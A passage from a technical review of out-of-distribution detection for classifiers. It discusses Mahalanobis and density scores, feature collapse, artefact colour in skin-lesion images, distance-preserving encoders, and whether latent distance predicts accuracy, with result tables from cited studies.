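Huang and colleagues also tested graded shifts, using 16 kinds of corruption at five severities on ImageNet photographs. For every detector, including the Mahalanobis one, the average AUROC rose with severity. This seems to conflict with the blur results of Xu-Darme and colleagues, but the tests differed. An average over 16 corruptions can rise even if AUROC falls for a few of them, and some of the corruptions were strong. Huang and colleagues also combined distances from several layers, with weights fitted to 1,000 ID and 1,000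 OOD images. Such a fit can give a layer a negative weight, so that a shorter distance counts as evidence that an image is OOD. A detector fitted without examples of the corruption would have no basis for that correction.

Natural blur was harder to detect. Networks trained on celebrity photographs without the label "blurry" had to flag photographs with it. The AUROC was 0.783 for the new detector and 0.739 for the Mahalanobis detector. Huang and colleagues suggest that the labels may be unreliable, or that real blur is more difficult to detect than simulated blur.

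It is unclear whether a colour-rotated photograph would end up near the common point. A green dog has the same outline and texture as the dogs in the training set, so weight changes that moved those dogs' features probably moved its features too. By contrast, an image of clothing has much less in common with a handwritten digit.

### Graded alterations of brain recordings

A test on electroencephalography (EEG) recordings suggests that inputs other than blurred photographs can also move inward. EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) trained one network to separate normal from abnormal recordings and another to diagnose dementia. They then altered two-second segments of test recordings to mimic plausible faults, such as the wrong sampling rate or electrodes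 connected in the wrong order, at three severities each.

The table gives the AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector that used each network's features just before the last layer:

| Alteration | Normal or abnormal: mild | Medium | Strong | Dementia: mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sampling rate (125, 150, 200 Hz instead of 100) | 0.548 | 0.594 | 0.654 | 0.544 | 0.586 | 0.640 |
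| Shuffled channels (10%, 50%, 100%) | 0.583 | 0.741 | 0.775 | 0.604 | 0.763 | 0.799 |
| Fast activity removed (above 45, 30, 15 Hz) | 0.500 | 0.506 | 0.541 | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.519 |
| Slow activity removed (below 2, 4, 8 Hz) | 0.348 | 0.321 | 0.285 | 0.263 | 0.252 | 0.153 |

Distance grew as the sampling-rate error or the channel shuffling became more severe. Changing the reference electrode, which has no natural order of severity, gave AUROCs between 0.786 and 0.925.

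Removing slow activity had the opposite effect. All six results were below chance, and they fell further as the filter removed more. An AUROC of 0.153 means that the unaltered segment had the larger distance in about 85% of pairs, so the filter moved points closer to the class means quite consistently. A detector that also flagged unusually short distances might have caught many of these segments.

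Bomatter and Gouk don't explain the reversal. Slow waves usually make up much of an EEG signal's amplitude, so filtering them out leaves a weaker signal, which may weaken the network's activations much as blurring an image does. If so, an alteration causes contraction when it removes what the encoder responds to, whether that is fine detail, as in a blurred photograph, or the slowest variation, as in these filtered recordings.

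The filter that removed fast activity hardly changed the Mahalanobis score, even at its strongest setting. However, the earlier noise-based test by Bomatter and colleagues, which uses a generative model instead of the classifier's features, detected the change in the recordings with an AUROC of 0.990 for the normal-or-abnormal task. The input had changed substantially, so the failure here lay in the classifier's features or in the distance computed from them.

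### Changing the colour of an added object

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, varied the colour of an alteration while keeping its type fixed. They trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using about 25,000 photographs with no ink marks, rulers or colour charts. The OOD images came from the same source but contained an artefact (something in the picture unrelated to the diagnosis), either ink or a colour chart.

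Artefacts can cause serious errors. In their conference slides, Anthony and colleagues report an accuracy of 90.8% on in-distribution images and 74.3% on out-of-distribution ones. Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points with black ink and about 20 with purple ink.

The researchers labelled artefacts by colour in 11,355 images from three public collections, covering skin, chest X-rays and factory products. The skin lesions had an average colour of (176, 116, 77), a reddish brown. The researchers counted an artefact in the skin images as similar to the lesions if its average colour was within 90 units of this in RGB space. Red, orange and yellow artefacts met this threshold, while green, blue, purple, grey and black ones did not.

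Anthony and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis detector was better at detecting red ink marks than black ones. One would expect the opposite, because black looks less like the lesions. The detector's AUROC was 0.770 for red ink, 31.5% higher than for black. If that percentage is relative, the AUROC for black was about 0.585. For green, purple and black ink together, it was 0.636.

The gap is large but based on few photographs. The collection had 1,481 images with only purple ink and 839 with only black, but 22 with only red and 22 with only green. Anthony and colleagues repeated the test with 25 trained networks, and the difference between red and green held across them. This accounts for variation between networks but not between photographs, since every network was tested on the same 22 red marks.

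The colour charts provide a larger sample, with 947 images in similar colours and 1,186 in dissimilar ones. The gap was much smaller for these charts (0.967 against 0.954). Anthony and colleagues had left out charts that covered more than a tenth of the picture, because detectors caught nearly all of those whatever their colour. The remaining charts were still easy for the Mahalanobis detector to catch, so colour could make little difference.

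Photographs with red charts might differ from those with blue charts in other ways, such as the camera or the clinic. To isolate the effect of colour, the researchers digitally recoloured the charts but kept their texture. Turning the red, orange and yellow charts black lowered the AUROC from 0.967 to 0.938. Giving the green, blue, grey and black charts the average colour of a lesion raised it from 0.954 to 0.961. Colour therefore affects detection, but only by one to three percentage points for these charts.

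The X-ray experiment changed what the network had learned while keeping the artefacts the same. The task was to recognise an enlarged heart, which looks bright on an X-ray. As artefacts, the researchers added small squares covering 1% of the image, with intensities from very dark to very bright. The Mahalanobis detector did better on bright squares, and its AUROC fell by an average of 6.31% from the brightest to the darkest. When the researchers trained new networks on X-rays with artificially darkened hearts, the detector did better on dark squares, and its AUROC fell by 4.28% from the darkest to the brightest. This is the best evidence that the effect depends on the object the classifier has learned to examine. If the detector were simply better at finding bright squares, darkening the hearts would not have reversed the result.

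The factory images add little because they include only 18 pills and 16 metal nuts with ink on them, and the two ink colours on the nuts were almost equally far from the colour of the metal (40.9 and 45.1 units). The supplementary material is also inconsistent, since its colour measurements put blue ink closer to the metal but the captions to its results treat black as the similar colour.

### How general the effect is

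Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detection methods with 3,795 combinations of settings, across seven benchmarks and three kinds of network. On the real skin images, AUROC was on average 7.1 percentage points lower for dissimilar colours than for similar ones with methods that use a network's internal features, and 1.5 points lower with methods based mainly on its output. The Mahalanobis drop averaged 7.3 points over ink and charts, and the nearest-neighbour drop was 8.2, so the effect isn't specific to one distance measure.

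One exception was a method that uses a diffusion model to reconstruct each image and measures the error pixel by pixel. It was the only one of the 40 methods with no drop on any of the three skin benchmarks, but it took almost five seconds per image, compared with about 12 milliseconds for the Mahalanobis detector. Two of the feature-based methods also had unusually small drops, though one of them detected artefacts poorly in every colour.

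The effect of colour also depends on the layer. Red ink was easier to detect than purple or black in most layers of the ResNet-18, but no easier in some. The main figures use the layer that worked best for each type of artefact. Someone deploying a detector would need labelled examples of the artefact to choose the layer this way, and might end up with one where the effect of colour is weaker, absent or stronger.

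### Why a less similar colour can be harder to detect

Anthony and colleagues say the effect arises because many detectors, including the Mahalanobis one, give less weight to movement in directions where the training images vary widely. Suppose red ink moves an image by 1 unit in a direction with a variance of 0.1, which adds 1²/0.1 = 10 to the squared distance. If black ink moves it by 5 units in a direction with a variance of 9, that adds only 5²/9 ≈ 2.8.

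To test this, they found the principal directions of the training features and measured how well each direction separated similar from dissimilar artefacts. Directions with more variance tended to separate the colours better, with a rank correlation of 0.47 in an early layer of the ResNet-18. The correlation fits the explanation, but it is moderate and doesn't show that discounting causes the drop.

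The results also fit another mechanism. A classifier trained on reddish-brown lesions may develop filters that respond strongly to those colours and weakly to others. Red ink would then activate many of the same filters, but in the wrong place and shape, while black ink would leave the features almost unchanged. The reversal with darkened hearts is compatible with both mechanisms. Comparing the raw latent displacements for red and black ink would help to separate them, because black ink must move the point a long way under the discounting mechanism but would not if the filters respond weakly to it.

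### Two attempted remedies

One remedy was to add colour jitter during training. The researchers randomly varied brightness, contrast and saturation, but not hue. The table gives the Mahalanobis detector's results on the ink images:

| Training | AUROC, red ink | AUROC, other colours | Change in classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jitter | 0.770 | 0.636 | – |
| Light jitter | 0.856 | 0.709 | −0.1 points |
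| Heavy jitter | 0.873 | 0.752 | −5.5 points |

Jitter made ink of every colour easier to detect, as it did for new classes in Tack and colleagues' experiments, but some colours were still easier to detect than others. For some other detectors, jitter widened or reversed this gap. Heavy jitter also made the classifier noticeably less accurate, which is a serious drawback in a medical system.

The other remedy was to remove the latent directions most sensitive to artefact colour. Anthony and colleagues identified five such directions from the colour charts, projected them out of the features and tested the detector on ink. The AUROC rose from 0.636 to 0.758 for dissimilar ink but hardly changed for red ink (0.770 to 0.775). The directions carried over from charts to ink, which suggests that they capture something about colour in general.

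However, removing ten directions instead of five lowered the AUROC to 0.537 for red ink and 0.594 for the other colours. Finding the directions also requires artefacts with colour labels, which a designer may not have. One of the five detectors tested with the projection got worse on both ink and charts.

Discounting alone does not easily explain the size of the improvement. When a Mahalanobis detector uses fewer directions and refits its covariance to them, no image's distance can increase, so detection improves only if ordinary images lose more distance than inked ones. If the detector had merely discounted the ink's movement along the five directions, removing them would have lost a little of the signal and brought little benefit. Perhaps ordinary skin photographs vary so irregularly along those directions that they obscure other evidence, or perhaps the ink pulled images towards the centre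 along them, as blur may do. A change in which layer worked best could also have contributed.

### Coloured ink and colour rotation

An ink mark adds an object with its own edges and shape and leaves the rest of the image as it was, while colour rotation recolours the whole image, including the lesion, without adding an object.

Many detectors average each feature over all positions in the image, so how far the features move depends partly on how much of the image a shift covers. If an artefact covers 1% of the positions and raises a feature by 20 there, the average rises by only 0.2. A colour rotation that raised the same feature by 1 everywhere would raise the average by 1. Averaging can therefore make small artefacts hard to detect, but it doesn't dilute the effect of rotating the colours of the whole image.

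The comparison between red and black ink also doesn't mainly measure the effect of hue, because black is nearly grey and no colour rotation turns red into black. Comparing red with green is closer to a colour rotation. Green ink was the easiest of the dissimilar colours to detect, which suggests that hue alone may have a smaller effect than the headline figure.

Rotating the hues of a skin photograph by 180° would turn the average lesion colour from (176, 116, 77) to (70, 130, 169), a medium blue. The colour moves about 141 units and passes the study's 90-unit limit for similarity at about 79°. But that limit was for comparing an artefact with an ordinary lesion beside it, and the rotation leaves no ordinary lesion in the image. If much of the movement is along high-variance colour directions, a blue lesion could get a lower score than its unusual appearance suggests. It could equally get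 a high score, because the rotation changes the region the classifier depends on. Measuring the Mahalanobis distance of the same photographs at a series of hue angles would show which effect is larger.

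## Unfamiliar inputs that land inside the training clusters

An encoder can map an unfamiliar image into the middle of a training cluster. The image's latent distance is then small, and changing the distance measure doesn't help, because the features no longer contain the difference the detector needs. Li and colleagues argue that classifiers inevitably map some unfamiliar inputs this way.

Their argument has four steps:

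1. Training rewards a classifier for learning features that separate its own classes from one another. It doesn't reward any other features.
2. An OOD image may differ from the training images only in features that the classifier had no reason to learn.
3. The encoder then gives the OOD image nearly the same feature vector as some training images.
4. A latent score depends on an image only through its feature vector, so the OOD image gets nearly the same score as those training images.

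The last step follows almost from logic alone, because if f(a) = f(b), every score computed from f gives a and b the same value. How often the third step happens is an empirical question. Training doesn't reward a network for keeping irrelevant information, but it doesn't always remove it either. Even Sun's untrained networks responded to hue, and a trained classifier may keep some of this response.

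Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, named the effect feature collapse. In their example, each input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, both drawn from a standard Gaussian. The label is the sign of x₁, with occasional errors, so the best classifier ignores x₂. The input (1, 1000) lies about a thousand standard deviations from the training data, but an encoder that discards x₂ gives it the same features as (1, 0). The training labels don't indicate whether x₂ is a medical measurement that a doctor would want a warning about or the temperature on a distant planet, which the classifier is right to ignore.

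Hue can be like x₂. A network can tell cats from trucks by shape, so a green cat may land in the cluster of ordinary cats.

### How much the features overlap

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), and it labelled 95% of test images correctly. They then used photographs of dogs as the OOD data. In a plot of the two main directions of variation, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. The network only had to tell cats from vehicles, and dogs also have features that separate the two, such as fur or legs.

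Collapse is unusually likely with only three classes. ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog, so a network trained on it must learn much finer distinctions. Li and colleagues therefore also tested four ImageNet classifiers, two ResNets and two vision transformers. For each, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned to separate ID features from the features of a particular OOD collection. Ordinary detectors have no examples from that collection to learn from, but even the oracle couldn't cleanly separate held-out ImageNet photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs whose classes don't overlap with ImageNet's thousand.

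Li and colleagues call the oracle's shortfall from a perfect AUROC irreducible error, which is too strong because the oracle is a linear classifier and can only draw a flat boundary. Huang and colleagues found that OOD features often gather near a centre. If the ID clusters surround them, no flat boundary separates the two groups, but distance to the nearest cluster can. The oracle's errors show that the features are hard to separate linearly, but the features may still contain some of the information that the oracle fails to use.

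### Relevant and irrelevant dimensions

A distance can also miss a difference that the features contain if many other dimensions add unrelated variation. To estimate this loss, Li and colleagues found the principal directions of the ID and OOD features together. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the best result, and recalculated the Mahalanobis distance. The AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. This estimate of the gain is optimistic because they used OOD data both to find the directions and to choose how many to keep.

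The idealised Gaussian detector from earlier shows why discarding dimensions can help. With 768 dimensions, it flagged only 35% of images whose squared displacement was 50. If the whole displacement lay in 32 known directions, a detector restricted to those directions would flag over 99% at the same 5% false-alarm rate.

It is hard to know which directions to keep. With one of the vision transformers, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection there but made it significantly worse on textures and nature photographs. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which uses only in-distribution data to discount irrelevant variation, gave the transformers little or no improvement on ImageNet-OOD. Anthony and colleagues needed artefacts with colour labels to find the directions they removed.

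Designing a detector for colour rotation is easier than designing one for a new class, because the designer can rotate the hues of the training images and measure the directions in which their latent representations move. But that detector would be specialised for hue and might be worse at detecting other shifts.

### Density and the probability of being OOD

Li and colleagues have a separate objection to density scores, which would apply even if the encoder discarded nothing. A density model estimates how common an input is among ID data, whereas a user wants to know how likely the input is to be OOD. If a share α of all inputs is OOD, Bayes' rule gives

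P(OOD | x) = α·p(x | OOD) / [α·p(x | OOD) + (1 − α)·p(x | ID)]

The probability that an input x is out-of-distribution (OOD) rather than in-distribution (ID) rises with the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID). A density detector estimates only the denominator. An input with a low ID density may have an even lower OOD density, in which case it is probably a rare ID input.

Unlike the density, the ratio also stays the same under a change of coordinates. Suppose the ID density is 0.4 at point A and 0.2 at point B, and the OOD density is 0.1 at both. The ratio is 1/4 at A and 1/2 at B, so an input at B is more likely to be OOD. If we stretch the coordinates fourfold around A, both densities there fall to a quarter of their values. The ID density at A is then 0.1, so a density detector ranks A as more suspicious than B, even though the ratio at A is still 1/4.

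A one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues shows that the exact ID density can even be a worse detector than a wrong one. ID values follow a Gaussian with mean 0, OOD values follow one with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The detector models the ID data as a Gaussian with mean μ and the same standard deviation, so it flags values far from μ. The table gives the resulting AUROC, and its last column repeats the calculation with the OOD mean at −2:

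| Mean of the model, μ | AUROC, OOD mean at 2 | AUROC, OOD mean at −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact) | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| Towards −∞ | 0.921 | 0.079 |

When the OOD mean is 2, the exact model loses some AUROC because it treats −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, although a value of −2 almost certainly comes from the ID data. Moving μ to the left corrects this. But as the last column shows, a wrong model helps only if its error happens to suit the OOD data, and a designer can't choose such an error without knowing where the OOD values lie. Of the three models, only the exact one works well in both cases.

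Li and colleagues found a similar conflict in real features. They fitted the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis detector to a ResNet-50's ImageNet features, then moved its covariance matrix step by step towards the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. At each step, the model fitted the ID features worse, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose. Once the covariance matrix reached the identity, the score was simply the straight-line distance to the nearest class mean. They also compared normalizing flows of different sizes trained on photographs of celebrities. The worst-fitting flows were poor at detecting CIFAR-10 images, but detection also worsened as the fit became very good. How closely a model fits its training data is therefore not a reliable sign of how well it detects OOD inputs.

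Detection is difficult partly because users don't want a warning about every difference. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with a thousand breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, a typical dog breed is a hundred times rarer than a typical cat breed. A model that captured these frequencies accurately would rate most dogs as more suspicious than most cats, which doesn't help a user who wants to detect other animals. Similarly, an accurate density model trained on cars might flag an ordinary car because it is a rare shade of green.

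Testing for typicality instead of density also requires choosing what to measure, and the choice can change the result. For a standard Gaussian cluster, a test based on distance from the centre flags a point at the exact centre, because in-distribution points lie in a shell much farther out. A test based on the average of a point's coordinates accepts the same point, because the coordinates of in-distribution points also average close to 0.

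### When low density is the best possible score

If OOD inputs are spread evenly over the space, p(x | OOD) is constant, and the ratio depends only on the ID density. Järve and colleagues prove that, in this case, ranking inputs by ID density gives the highest possible AUROC. The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard statistical result that ranking by the ratio gives the best detection rate at every false-alarm rate.

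A suitable change of coordinates can make the exact density model work in the Gaussian example, because whether the OOD data are uniform depends on the coordinates. If each value x is replaced by u, the share of the OOD distribution that lies below x, the OOD values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The ID density in the new coordinate is e^(2 − 2x), which falls as x rises. The exact density model therefore flags the largest values first and reaches an AUROC of 0.921, the best possible for this pair of distributions. But constructing u requires the OOD distribution, which the designer doesn't know. Järve and colleagues suggest that a suitable space always exists and leave the question to future work. Even if someone proved this, designers would still need a way to find the space from ID data alone.

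Ordinary latent spaces don't appear to be suitable in this sense. Huang and colleagues and *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) both report that OOD features gather in one region instead of spreading out, so the proof doesn't guarantee that density is the best score in these spaces.

### Broader training

An encoder trained on more varied images has to learn more distinctions, so it should collapse fewer of them. Li and colleagues tested this with twelve models that differed in size and pretraining. The largest, a version of DINOv2 trained without labels on an internet-scale image collection, still had an oracle error above 5% on ImageNet-OOD. Across the models, the best of six ordinary detection scores performed worse than the oracle.

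Detection improved clearly with the large DINOv2 model. At the usual threshold, a detector based on the highest class probability accepted 77.4% of ImageNet-OOD photographs as familiar with a ResNet-50 and 56.2% with DINOv2. A detector based on the largest class score did better with DINOv2, but still accepted 44.8%.

In some models, part of the apparent gain comes from training on the test classes. The ImageNet-OOD photographs come from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that several of the best models used for pretraining. Li and colleagues found that AUROC was much higher for these models, although their accuracy on ImageNet hardly differed. Broader pretraining may also do little to help detect colour-rotated images if training includes strong colour jitter.

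Another option is to give the classifier examples of OOD images and an extra class for them. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It put bottles and cans in the extra class but often failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. They separately trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of outliers. This improved the detection of most new classes, but accuracy on covariate-shifted images fell by over 10%. A network trained this way could get better at rejecting unknown animals but worse at labelling a familiar animal in unusual light.

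### Features from several layers

Earlier layers may keep information that the last layer discards. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) proposes PRISM, a detector that combines features from shallow and deep layers. PRISM averages each layer's features over the image, scales them to length 1 and joins them into a single vector. It then finds the 512 main directions in which the ID vectors vary. The score multiplies the Mahalanobis distance within those directions by the squared length of the part of the vector outside them.

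On three medical imaging tasks, PRISM's average AUROC was 0.949, compared with 0.841 for Mahalanobis++ on the last layer. On ImageNet, the two detectors were almost equal, at 0.900 and 0.899. The ImageNet tests mainly involve new classes, whereas medical collections often differ in equipment and image quality, which early layers may capture better than late ones. If so, earlier layers may also help detect colour rotation, although PRISM's tests didn't include it.

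The most informative layer depends on the OOD data. With layer weights learned from OOD examples, the original multi-layer Mahalanobis detector had an average AUROC of 0.984 on the medical tasks but 0.544 on ImageNet. PRISM avoids choosing layers, but many of its errors on natural images come from overlap between ID and OOD images, including pictures where the unfamiliar object takes up a small part of an otherwise familiar scene.

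### Encoders that preserve distances

Designers can also try to prevent collapse during training. An encoder is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants K_L and K_U such that, for all inputs x and x′,

K_L · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K_U · d(x, x′)

where d is a distance between inputs. The lower bound rules out collapse. If an image is at least a distance D from every training image, its latent point is at least K_L·D from every training point. The upper bound stops a tiny change to the input from causing a large latent displacement.

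Van Amersfoort and colleagues tried to prevent collapse in DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), which learns a centre for each class and scores an image by its distance to the nearest one. During training, a penalty pushes the slope of the summed class scores with respect to the pixels towards 1. The penalty improved results on a two-dimensional test problem, but they call their explanation of why it works speculative. It controls the size of the slope but not its direction, so it doesn't rule out collapse. For example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ has a slope of exactly 1 everywhere but ignores x₂.

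*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced SNGP, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process. SNGP uses residual layers, which add a correction g(h) to their input h. Spectral normalisation limits how far g can stretch distances. If g stretches them by at most a factor α below 1, the correction can cancel at most a share α of the distance between two inputs, so the layer preserves at least 1 − α of it. SNGP also replaces the classifier's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training features.

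The guarantee weakens with depth. With α = 0.5, ten layers might shrink a distance to a thousandth or stretch it 58-fold. In practice, convolutional layers performed best with a looser limit, and the SNGP paper leaves open whether distance preservation explains the method's success. The lower bound also can't hold for every possible image, only among realistic photographs at best, because a continuous map from 150,528 pixel values to 768 features must send some different inputs to the same point.

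DDU, or deep deterministic uncertainty, combines spectral normalisation and residual layers with a simpler score. After training, it fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and flags images with a low density. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, compared it with the other methods, using CIFAR-10 as the ID data. The baseline measures how evenly an ordinary classifier spreads its probabilities over the classes, and the ensemble averages five separately trained networks:

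| Method | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU roughly matched the ensemble while using a single network. It did much worse when ImageNet was the ID data and ImageNet-O, a difficult collection of photographs from other classes, was the OOD data. Its AUROC was then 0.594 with a ResNet-50 and 0.632 with a wider network, though the baseline was at chance. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still ranks SNGP among the strongest single-model methods.

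These comparisons don't establish how much distance preservation contributes, because DDU differs from the ordinary classifier in its score as well as its encoder. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger contrast, with one method's AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers rising from 0.498 without the bi-Lipschitz constraint to 0.959 with it. But the constrained version used a residual network and the unconstrained one used VGG-19, an older design without residual connections. A second method, tested on the same two networks, improved only from 0.876 to 0.958.

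Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) ran a more direct test in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* by varying the strength of the constraint in DUQ, SNGP and DDU. They found no strong correlation between its strength and the quality of OOD detection. They also tested how well the scores separated correct from incorrect labels as handwritten digits were rotated by up to 180°. Only a fourth method improved clearly with stronger regularisation. That method trains the network so that a decoder can reconstruct information about the input from the network's features, and it doesn't try to preserve distances.

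Postels and colleagues suspect that the input distance is the cause. The constraint usually preserves straight-line distance between pixel values, which corresponds poorly to how different two photographs look. If an image consists of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moving the stripes sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. Each pixel moves 442 units, although the picture looks the same. Rotating the terracotta colour from earlier by 30° moves each pixel only 58 units. For images of equal size, the lower bound on latent movement is therefore 7.6 times as high for the invisible shift as for the visible change of colour. An encoder that preserved pixel distances would bring back some of the problems that made pixel space unsuitable.

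### Scores that point the wrong way

Overlap between ID and OOD features can reduce a detector's performance to chance or below. For example, an ID cluster might be a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, and an unfamiliar class might have the same centre but 10% less spread in every direction. The unfamiliar class's average squared distance from the centre is then 81, compared with 100 for the ID points, and the AUROC is about 0.15. If the unfamiliar class has 10% more spread instead, the AUROC is about 0.83. Reversing the score would raise the first AUROC to about 0.85 but lower the second to about 0.17.

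Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Test*, looked for such inversions in a common kind of benchmark. In each of three ten-class image collections, they held out one class at a time as the OOD data and used the other nine, without labels, as the ID data. They applied three detectors, including nearest-neighbour distance, to the pixels and to the latent space of a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. They also measured "leakage", the average share of an image's nearest neighbours that belong to a different class. With ten equally common classes and no class structure, leakage would be about 90%.

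| Collection and space | Leakage | AUROCs below 0.5 | AUROCs within 0.05 of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), pixels | 24% | 3% | 7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, latent | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10, pixels | 76% | 43% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, latent | 79% | 50% | 3% |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes), pixels | 78% | 43% | 43% |
| Imagenette, latent | 84% | 50% | 33% |

In CIFAR-10's latent space, half of the AUROCs were below 0.5, but only 3% were close to 0.5. The scores did carry information about the held-out class, but whether a high score meant familiar or unfamiliar depended on the class. Reversing the scores wouldn't fix this, because a detector's users can't know in advance which unfamiliar class it will meet. Leakage predicts the problem only roughly, since Fashion-MNIST had nearly the same leakage in both spaces but far more AUROCs below 0.5 in the latent space.

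Ascárate and colleagues didn't test classifier features. Training a classifier separates the classes it knows, which should reduce leakage among them, but it doesn't prevent a held-out class from overlapping with them, as the dogs among the cats illustrate. Colour rotation could also produce inversions if it moved some colours towards the centre of a cluster and others away from it. The average AUROC could then be near 0.5 even though the detector flags most rotated red objects and scores rotated blue ones as more familiar than the originals.

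## What a large latent distance justifies doing

A large latent distance is evidence that an input is unusual. Users often want to know instead whether the model's answer is wrong or whether to reject the input. These three questions can have different answers for the same image.

Suppose a classifier picks the class with the nearest mean. The dog mean is at (0, 0), the truck mean is at (10, 0), and the detector flags any point more than 5 units from both. A colour-rotated dog at (1, 12) is about 12 units from the dog mean and 15 from the truck mean, so the classifier labels it correctly but the detector flags it. An ordinary photograph of a dog at (6, 0) is 6 units from the dog mean and 4 from the truck mean, so the classifier labels it a truck and the detector accepts it.

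### Distance and accuracy on radar images

Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested whether latent distance could stand in for accuracy. They trained 50 copies of a small ResNet to recognise ten kinds of target in simulated radar images, adding heavy noise during training because this helped the networks to cope with real radar images. The detector used nearest-neighbour distance, with a threshold set to flag about 1% of images like those used in training. The table gives the ranges for the four networks they examined most closely:

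| Test images | Flagged | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from a steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |

Leaving out the noise made the simulated images unfamiliar, but the networks still labelled nearly all of them correctly. The detector flagged far fewer of the real images, on which the networks made more mistakes. Rainey and colleagues conclude that the detector poorly predicts whether a classifier can handle a set of images. The evidence covers only one small architecture and 114 images from the steeper angle. They also used some of the real images to choose the noise level, so accuracy on those may be slightly overstated.

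Distance was somewhat useful for predicting which real images a network would mislabel. In all four networks, accuracy was 11 to 24 percentage points lower on flagged real images than on unflagged ones. The most accurate network labelled 78% of its flagged images correctly and 92% of the others. Rejecting every flagged image would have prevented 96 mistakes but discarded 336 correct labels, and 76 mistakes would have remained among the accepted images.

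One response is to use separate scores for unfamiliarity and for likely mistakes. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept a label only if the image passes a threshold on each. They also show that improving one score can harm the other. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another, detected handwritten digits as OOD better than an ordinarily trained network did, but its confidence was a worse guide to its own mistakes on CIFAR-100 images. Adding an OOD score to the confidence score helped a lot when the OOD images were very different from the training images, but only slightly when they were similar.

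### Predicting accuracy for a whole collection

Latent features can be more informative about accuracy when there are many images to compare. In *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023) first showed that distance from the training data is not enough to predict accuracy. They measured the Fréchet distance between CIFAR-10 and corrupted copies of it, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of features. Two of the corrupted sets had almost the same distance, 223.4 and 224.0, but the classifier's accuracy was 61% on one and 47% on the other.

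Their alternative, the Dispersion Score, measures how far apart the shifted images' own clusters are. It groups the images by the labels the classifier gives them, so it needs no correct labels. If group j has m_j images and mean μ_j, the mean of all the images is μ, and there are k classes, then

S = log [ Σ m_j ‖μ_j − μ‖² / (k − 1) ]

The score is high when the groups are far apart and falls when a corruption makes them overlap. On corrupted copies of Tiny ImageNet, a straight line fitted to the score explained 97% of the variation in error on average, compared with 85% for the Fréchet distance. The score worked with as few as 50 images. Estimating accuracy from it still requires some labelled, shifted datasets to fit the line.

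*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the Dispersion Score and nine other methods on a harder task. Each method had to rank classifiers of different designs by their accuracy on one shifted collection, rather than rank many corrupted collections for one classifier. The Dispersion Score's rank correlation with accuracy was 0.90 on corrupted CIFAR-10, but 0.27 on corrupted Tiny ImageNet and 0.23 on drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Over all 29 collections it averaged 0.47, compared with 0.34 for MaNo, a newer method based on the classifier's outputs, and 0.68 for a simple count of the images on which the classifier's confidence exceeds a fitted threshold. However, only the Dispersion Score ranked classifiers well on a set of chest X-rays.

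Confident mistakes are a particular problem for methods that estimate accuracy without labels. Yu and colleagues describe classifiers that learned to associate blond hair with women and confidently labelled blond men as not blond. Features can form well-separated groups even when many of the labels are wrong. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) adds that these methods commonly assume that the relation between inputs and correct labels has not changed, which unlabelled data cannot confirm.

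### Rejecting images the model can handle

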